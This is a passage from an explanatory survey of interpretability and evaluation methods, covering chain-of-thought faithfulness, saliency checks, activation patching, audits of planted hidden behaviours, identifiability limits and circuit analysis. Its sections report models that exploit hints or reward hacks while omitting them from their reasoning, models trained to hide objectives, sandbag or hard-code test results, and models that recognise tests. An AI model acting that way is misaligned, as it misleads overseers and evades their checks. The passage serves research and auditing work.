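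Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such penalties are one reason a model might leave things out, but not the only one. In the 2025 Anthropic study, according to Young, some models learned to exploit hints during reinforcement learning that rewarded only their answers, and still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal some kinds of cheating. Bürger and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues used written reasoning to detect reward hacks in coding tasks with high reliability.

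### Do harder tasks make the reasoning more informative?

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that these results were mixed because most of the failures came from tasks the model could do without writing anything down. A model can copy a hint without written steps, so any steps it writes may only justify an answer it has already reached. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to put its intermediate results in the text, where a reader can follow them.

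*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides some support for the first half of this argument. It measured how much each reasoning step affected the outcome for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The model chose the option suggested by the hint 37% of the time without seeing the hint and 95% of the time with it. With the hint, most of the written steps made no real difference to the answer.

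Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is harder. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and changed one step of its reasoning, for instance by replacing a 2 with a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from the altered step. If the model then gave a wrong answer, it had probably followed the altered step.

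For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, this happened in 3.9% of trials on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these tasks, in the same order, was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. On the school problems, it nearly always continued as if the altered step weren't there.

These three figures are not quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others. They therefore tried each kind of change on both easy and hard tasks. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of trials on difficult multi-step arithmetic but only 3.9% on school mathematics, where altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5%. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of change.

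The results on statements may partly reflect suggestibility. Some of the changes inserted a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, and a model unsure of the answer might accept such a claim from any source. This is less of a worry for arithmetic, where the model has to use the altered number in its next calculation.

A model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 followed the altered steps much less often, and difficulty affected it less. Jia and Mu treat a correct final answer as evidence that the text did not determine the outcome. But a model that notices a false step and corrects it has also used the text. The test may therefore underestimate how much reasoning models rely on what they write.

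Jia and Mu claim only that the text affects the answer, and leave open whether it reports everything else that does. Bürger and colleagues tested this second question on tasks where the model needed its written reasoning. In one of them, models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families had to diagnose patients from details such as age, sex and laboratory results. The researchers removed one detail at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. From this they calculated

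R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

where p₁ is the probability of that diagnosis with the detail and p₀ the probability without it. If a model gives the correct diagnosis 60% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 45% of the time when it doesn't, R is 25%. At least a quarter of its correct answers must then have depended on the patient's sex, so a complete account would mention that influence at least as often. If the reasoning mentions it in only 5% of the correct answers, it falls far short.

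To ensure the written reasoning was necessary, Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same diagnosis without it. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model could not have been justifying a diagnosis it had already reached, because it needed the reasoning to reach one.

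A good account arguably needn't list every detail that makes a diagnosis slightly more likely. Bürger and colleagues partly allow for this by ignoring details that change the probability by less than 8 percentage points. Whether a larger effect deserves a mention depends on the reader's purpose. A doctor checking the diagnosis may not need the account to mention the patient's sex, but someone checking the model for bias does.

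Their explanation is that a task can require a model to write out some steps without requiring it to write out everything that influences the answer. For example, a model might have to write out the conversion of laboratory results into other units, but take the patient's age into account while computing a single token. The text would then show the conversion but not the effect of age. Age might also slightly affect many of the steps without any of them being about age.

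Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that written reasoning becomes reliable when the influence takes many consecutive tokens to work out. They think this was probably the case in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, where monitoring worked almost perfectly. If the hypothesis is right, a monitor should have a better chance of catching a complicated plan to cheat than a simple prejudice. However, they note that a model might still write about something unrelated while it works on the plan, especially if its training has penalised what it writes.

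The argument also depends on how much a model can do between written tokens. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model that can do more of a hard task this way has to write less of it out.

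## How can a reading of visible behaviour be checked?

An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, so researchers need to test it as well as read it. The easiest test is to check whether the explanation depends on the trained model at all. For stronger tests, researchers remove the features that supposedly matter or change the model's internal states. They can also try an explanation method on a system whose workings they already know.

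### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. One of many variants, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which makes the map look much cleaner.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and redrew the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that shows how the trained network recognises a bird should change a great deal.

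They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real or random diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer to draw a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input had mixed results. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of their values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, but the outline of the bird was still visible. Both methods multiply by the image, so its outline appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

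Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. The pictures looked strikingly similar. A viewer would probably find an outline of the bird a sensible explanation, even though a program that cannot recognise birds can draw one.

Passing these tests proves little, since a saliency map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that failing them may not prove much either. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to mark, so the correct maps for a trained and a random network could look alike.

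Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the right label depended only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed, because it marked just the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is probably too weak to choose between methods. Their criticism helps defend the method, but someone who sees a neat outline of the only object in a photograph still can't tell whether it reflects anything the network learned.

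### Removing the features that supposedly matter

If the marked pixels matter, the network should do worse when they are deleted. Serrano and Smith used the same reasoning when they set attention weights to zero. Deleting pixels takes little computation, but it creates images unlike any the network saw in training, and the network may fail because of the grey patches rather than the missing information.

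Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered photographs, and the original network failed mainly because they looked unfamiliar.

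The ROAR ("remove and retrain") test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important from both the training and the test images, then trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. A good method should reduce accuracy more than random deletion does. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random deletion or an edge detector. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Averaging a method's maps over 15 slightly noisy copies of the image did not help, but squaring the values before averaging helped a great deal.

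The researchers also tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features were gone.

But retraining also means the researchers are no longer testing the original network. Suppose a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow, and a map correctly marks the snow. If the researchers delete the snow and retrain, the new network may learn to use the animals' ears and do just as well. ROAR would then count a faithful map as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is removed, so they delete pixels in stages and look for a sudden drop.

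*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by their ROAR scores alone, because the scores depend partly on the structure of the data. It recommends also reporting other factors, such as how much a map's values vary across the image. Such variation probably matters because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so when scattered pixels are deleted, much of their information remains in the pixels around them. Deleting a solid patch removes that information too. The most successful methods in the ROAR experiments seemed to delete whole objects, so part of their advantage may have come from the shape of the deleted area.

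### Changing an internal state

Researchers can avoid both grey patches and retraining by changing the network's internal state while it runs. In activation patching, they copy a state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, gives an example. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that state was enough to produce the change. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else.

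The result depends on where the researcher makes the change. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies an image model that counts objects. Copying the state for an extra object into a run with one object changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying the state for the first object from a one-object run into a two-object run changed the count from 2 to 1. By then, information about the total had apparently reached the first object's position. A researcher who copied only the extra object's state, and only in a middle layer, might have concluded that this state didn't affect the count.

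The direction of copying matters too. Researchers can spoil one part of a working run, or restore one part of a failing run. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both supply a name that the model needs:

| How the model uses the heads | Result of spoiling only A | Result of restoring only A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Answer stays right | Answer becomes right |
| It needs both heads | Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays wrong |

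When either head is enough, spoiling A makes it look unimportant. When the model needs both, restoring A makes it look unimportant. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the difference between the two experiments as an interaction:

interaction = Y(both) − Y(only A) − Y(only the rest) + Y(neither)

Here Y is the model's score when the named parts are in their working state. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the table's upper row and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the lower row. An interaction of zero means that A contributes the same amount regardless of the state of the rest of the model.

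These interactions occur in real models. GPT-2, an older language model, has backup heads that do little until the heads they stand in for stop working, so spoiling a backup head has almost no effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by importance in both directions. The two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.996) on a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a task of choosing the right name, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in a larger version of the model. In the small version, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads did less damage than replacing those of the 26 heads thought to perform the task.

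Changing two parts together can reveal interactions that changing one at a time misses. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared the two approaches in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, the joint change made the expected interaction more than ten times as visible. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore looks for a pattern in which restoring a state brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, and both effects hold on new examples. Researchers should also change unrelated states to check that doing so doesn't have the same effect.

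### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Even a perfectly executed intervention can suggest the wrong interpretation. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know exactly how this processor works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to that description. They used a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

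They first removed transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they were specialised for that game. Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two digits. The experiment correctly showed which transistors were necessary for a game, but not what they did.

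Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, even though larger groups were far more coordinated than independent transistors would be.

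Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly detected that the registers influenced the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it falsely detected a connection between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

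Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The researchers could recognise them because they had 25 known signals for comparison, which someone studying an unfamiliar system would not have. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one type. The wiring diagram made the simulation possible, but it didn't explain the computation either.

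A brain differs from a processor in many ways. Starting up a game also involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Their results are therefore a good reason to choose simple, well-controlled tasks, as well as to be cautious about the methods.

### Language models with planted behaviours

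Nobody has a complete description of a large language model to check an analysis against, but researchers can train a behaviour into the model and see whether others find it. In the hint experiments on written reasoning, researchers similarly plant a known influence in the prompt.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders. The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare techniques reliably, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that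 deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench makes such exercises repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any was right.

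With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. Tools that used the model's internal states raised the success rate with some models and lowered it with others. Steering those states towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

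A tool can also reveal the right evidence without the agent making use of it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The success rates therefore measure how well a particular agent uses a tool, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence.

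Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when tools that inspect a model's internals reveal more than the model's own explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models were trained to explain their true rule, some to give a false one, and some were not trained to explain their decisions at all. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

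When the explanations were true, asking for them raised accuracy from 73.0% with the ten decisions alone to 81.8%, and no internal tool did better. When they were false, asking for them reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. Methods based on gradients added about 3 to 5 percentage points whether or not the explanations were true, while sparse autoencoders and the other internal tools made little difference. Plain gradients had done no better than chance in the ROAR test. Finding which of ten named facts affects a decision may be much easier than ranking thousands of pixels, and a method's result on one kind of task is a poor guide to its result on another.

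Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same quirks in models, including false beliefs about baking cakes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with internal tools in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's ordinary training data, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice.

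Planting a behaviour can also damage a model and make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that harmed their general abilities less. They then tried the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's output into word predictions as if it came from the last layer. Its results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so some of its poor results in Pando may have come from damage to the models.

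In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that language models showed in response to real users' prompts, instead of planting behaviours themselves. They then changed the prompts to find out what caused the behaviours. Another model had to predict whether a given change would affect the behaviour. Three internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, though they had helped to find planted behaviours.

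Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them.

### Choosing a case where two interpretations disagree

Someone with an interpretation can start by writing down what it predicts before seeing the output, as people do in forward simulation. They can then think of a rival interpretation and look for an input on which the two predict different results. If the system's answers vary, they need to run that input several times.

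For example, Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing a function with two parameters, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance by giving it as 2 to 9.

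The model may have been misled by the names or unable to follow the arithmetic. Trying other numbers would not help much, because both explanations predict mistakes there too. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" distinguishes the two explanations, because the arithmetic stays the same. When the researchers did this, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

The mistake persisted when the researchers called the parameters "upper" and "lower", which also suggest the ends of a range, but it became rare with "multiplier" and "offset". Any new names would have helped if the model had associated the original wording with a wrong answer, a possibility the previous result had not ruled out.

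## What can observation from outside not settle?

Renaming two parameters showed why Gemma made its mistake because the researchers had thought of both rival explanations, and the two predicted different results. Observers often have neither advantage. Two systems may give the same output on every input anyone has tried but differ on an untried one. Two different mechanisms may even give the same output on every possible input.

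### Moore's theorem

A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its outputs depend on the states it passes through. In 1956, the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown sequential machine from among all such machines, because some other machine would always have given the same responses.

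Suppose someone presses the only button on a box 1,000 times and the box's lamp stays dark. The lamp may never light, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 1,001. One more press would expose that counter, but not one set to 1,002. However many presses leave the lamp dark, a counter set to a higher number would have produced the same record.

This argument assumes that the box can have any number of states, because a counter uses a new state for every press it counts. Suppose the observer knows that the box has at most 1,000 states. The experiment takes the box through a sequence of 1,001 states, including the one it started in, so at least one state must appear twice. From then on the box can only repeat what it did before, so the observer has proved, without opening it, that no future press will light the lamp.

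Moore showed that a bound on the number of states also makes it possible to identify machines with several buttons, under two further conditions. The machine must be able to get from any state to any other, so that no press makes a state permanently unreachable. It must also have no two states that respond identically to every sequence of presses, since no experiment could show whether a machine has both states or only one.

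A language model runs on a finite computer, so it has a bound too, but one far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a separate difficulty for SHAP, which loses information by condensing many outputs into a few credits, whereas Moore's observer cannot identify the machine even with the full record.

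### How much can a thousand tests rule out?

A rule that answers yes or no based on 20 yes/no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. If two such rules differ in only one case, 1,000 different cases chosen at random have about a 0.1% chance of including it. For an even chance, the tester would have to try half of all the cases.

There are also 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, because each case can have either answer. Each new test eliminates half of those that remain, so after 1,000 tests, 2¹⁰⁴⁷⁵⁷⁶ rules still fit. But if the tester knows that the rule copies or reverses one of the 20 inputs, there are only 40 candidates, and a dozen random tests will identify the right one more than 99% of the time. If that assumption is false, the tests may not reveal it, because a rule that copies one input in every case but one would nearly always pass.

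Testers often care less about identifying the rule than about how often the system fails. If it fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

Someone who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. Over ten million uses, the true number of failures may be zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. The limit is roughly 3/n for n trials without a failure, so lowering it to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million such trials.

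### The clock and the pizza

Testing every input would settle what a system does, but it might not settle how. A well-known example comes from modular addition, the task on which Nanda and colleagues studied grokking. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which has only 3,481 possible inputs, few enough to check every answer. They concluded that a network with ordinary attention used one method, and a similar network with fixed, equal attention weights used another.

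Both methods place the numbers around a circle. In the clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, the network adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, so their sum, 180°, is the position of 6.

In the pizza method, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The pairs 2 and 4 and 1 and 5 both add up to 6, and their midpoints are in the direction of 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their midpoint is on the opposite side, towards 9. All the pairs whose answer is 6 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network works out which line the midpoint is closest to, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

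The two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle by which the position on the circle changes when a number goes up by one. On the twelve-hour clock, the clock method always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza method gives it 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 1 and 7. The last two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is there too, although the answer is different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that nearly are get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

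If both networks answer every question correctly, someone who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart. Someone who also sees the scores can check whether the score for the right answer depends on the gap between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the gap accounts for all the variation in the score, to 1, where it accounts for none. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. So whether several mechanisms fit all the observations, a problem called underdetermination, depends on how much of the output the observer sees.

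Whether observation can distinguish two methods also depends on the test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial data from each method and found that the mathematical patterns of either one accounted for 81% of the variance in the other's data. A researcher who had considered only one method could easily mistake such a fit for confirmation.

Other researchers doubt that there are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both methods as versions of a more abstract one, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in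 every group.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza method's disc-shaped pattern inside it. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

The two groups disagreed even though both could read every weight of these networks. They disagree partly about how much detail "the same algorithm" should cover. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can search a graph by the same strategy while storing their data differently. Whether a network adds angles or averages points is a more definite question, but the groups have not yet agreed on that either.

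### When does the mechanism matter?

The mechanism makes no difference to someone who only ever asks those 3,481 questions and gets the right answers, but it starts to matter when the inputs are new. The networks in the grokking experiments memorised their training questions before they learned the rule, and a test that reused those questions would not have distinguished memorisation from knowledge of the rule.

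Which algorithm a network uses can also matter when someone modifies the network. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every question wrong for certain gaps between the two numbers. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%. Compressing or editing two networks that give the same answers may therefore make them fail on different questions.

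Another difficulty is that findings about one model may not apply to another, even when both perform equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon problem, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set for a task contains all the models that perform about as well as the best one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one arbitrary member of this set, since another training run could have produced an equally accurate model that works differently. It cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues in which explanations of models with nearly identical accuracy contradicted each other, with the same feature counting in favour of a result in one model and against it in another.

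In the town where postcodes reveal people's incomes exactly, a loan model that used only income and one that used only postcodes would agree about every resident. If a resident got a pay rise without moving house, only the income model's score would change. A bank that retrained its model every year might switch from one to the other with no change in accuracy, and last year's advice to rejected applicants would no longer be correct.

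Explanations of a single model can still be useful. A rejected applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision, even if the bank could have trained a different one. The problem is more serious for people who use the explanation to draw conclusions about lending in general or about next year's model. To address this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes fixing a list of over 33,000 concepts before training and building the model so that its output is a sum of contributions from those concepts and a remainder. Explanations from different training runs then use the same vocabulary, though two runs could still give the same concept different weights.

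### Models that recognise tests

The 0.3% limit assumes that a system treats a test case as it would treat the same case in ordinary use. A language model that recognises a test may treat it differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of both open-weight and commercial models recognising tests. In one case, a leading model wrote so often that it was being tested that an outside evaluator considered the results unreliable and declined to assess the model's alignment.

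Heidari and colleagues looked inside six open-weight models for signs that they recognize when they are being tested. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues, in which the prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences in the model's internal state across these pairs and used this average to score prompts from real conversations and from a published honesty test. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen real prompt scored as more like ordinary use than a randomly chosen test prompt more than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

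Across the six models, at least 93.9% of responses to the honesty test gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal score barely predicted which responses would give such a sign, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every layer.

Test questions differ from ordinary conversation in style, so the internal score may partly reflect style. The study also measured only whether the models recognized tests, not whether they behaved differently in real use. Still, it gives testers a reason not to assume that a model mistook a test for real use just because it didn't mention a test.

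Suppose a model fails in 2% of real uses but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, some failures are almost certain to appear. If it recognises 900, the other 100 will show no failures about 13% of the time. If it recognises every test, a million tests will show no failures. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 tests would report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, well below the true rate. The calculation should include only the tests that the model did not recognise, but the tester doesn't know which those were. Adding more tests of the same kind lowers the reported limit without making it more trustworthy. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real use would help more.

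### Does looking inside remove these limits?

Anyone who opened the box with the button and the lamp could look for a counter instead of pressing the button forever. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for AI systems. Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have to guess which inputs might cause trouble. With white-box access (to the weights, internal activity and gradients), they can use the gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities it does not normally show.

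Some problems are hard to trace from outside even after an auditor has found them. If a system refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to see documents and training data as well, which could show, for instance, whether the model was trained on the test questions. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights.

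Companies have not always welcomed such access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it considers the minimum that an informative audit needs. It argues that such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any design, and carries less risk than access to the internals. It also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful if the system can recognise an audit. But the paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues. More access also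 doesn't guarantee better results. In the AuditBench exercises with planted behaviours, the most successful tool worked from outside.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A network's weights determine its output for every input, but they do not include an explanation. To find one, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour by itself, and then work out what its parts do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure leads to a single explanation.

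Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking for the first without the second and then for the second without the first. The researchers tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave all the right answers. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps.

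They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that might carry out the steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the formula always had the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change to the neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so even experiments on the network's internal states did not show which formula it used.

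Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter, so there are probably fewer than 85 truly different explanations. The perfect matches for two different formulas are harder to dismiss. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, which fits the researchers' expectation that such a network would have less spare capacity.

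Larger models also have many circuits for the same behaviour, but different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". The search found different circuits when the researchers changed only how common the tokens were, and also when they simply repeated the search. But circuits extracted with rare tokens worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

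Conversely, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a single circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well while combining several mechanisms, which the model uses for different examples of the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are similar across examples, but also across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between its examples.

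Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons in a group are needed to change a model's answer. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* was "Scar", but the model first had to work out that the main character was Simba. When Yavuz copied in the states of 12 neurons from a run that asked only who the main character was, the model answered "Simba" instead. Copying random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in one model.

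Across three models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 questions of this kind. On 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. So it would be wrong to call either subset "the neurons responsible", even though the experiment on each was sound.

In another test, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Yavuz then gave the chosen neurons the values they had during questions about other countries, and almost nothing changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on that activity but apparently did not get the name of the city from it.

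Setting the neurons to zero could not distinguish between those two interpretations, but replacing the neurons' values did. Such a test may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same result for every experiment. If two explanations of a network were related in this way, no intervention could decide between them.

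## Is understanding without transparency good enough?

Even experiments on a network's internal states may not establish how it works, so people who rely on such systems have to decide how much understanding they need. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much is enough, partly because they have different uses in mind.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

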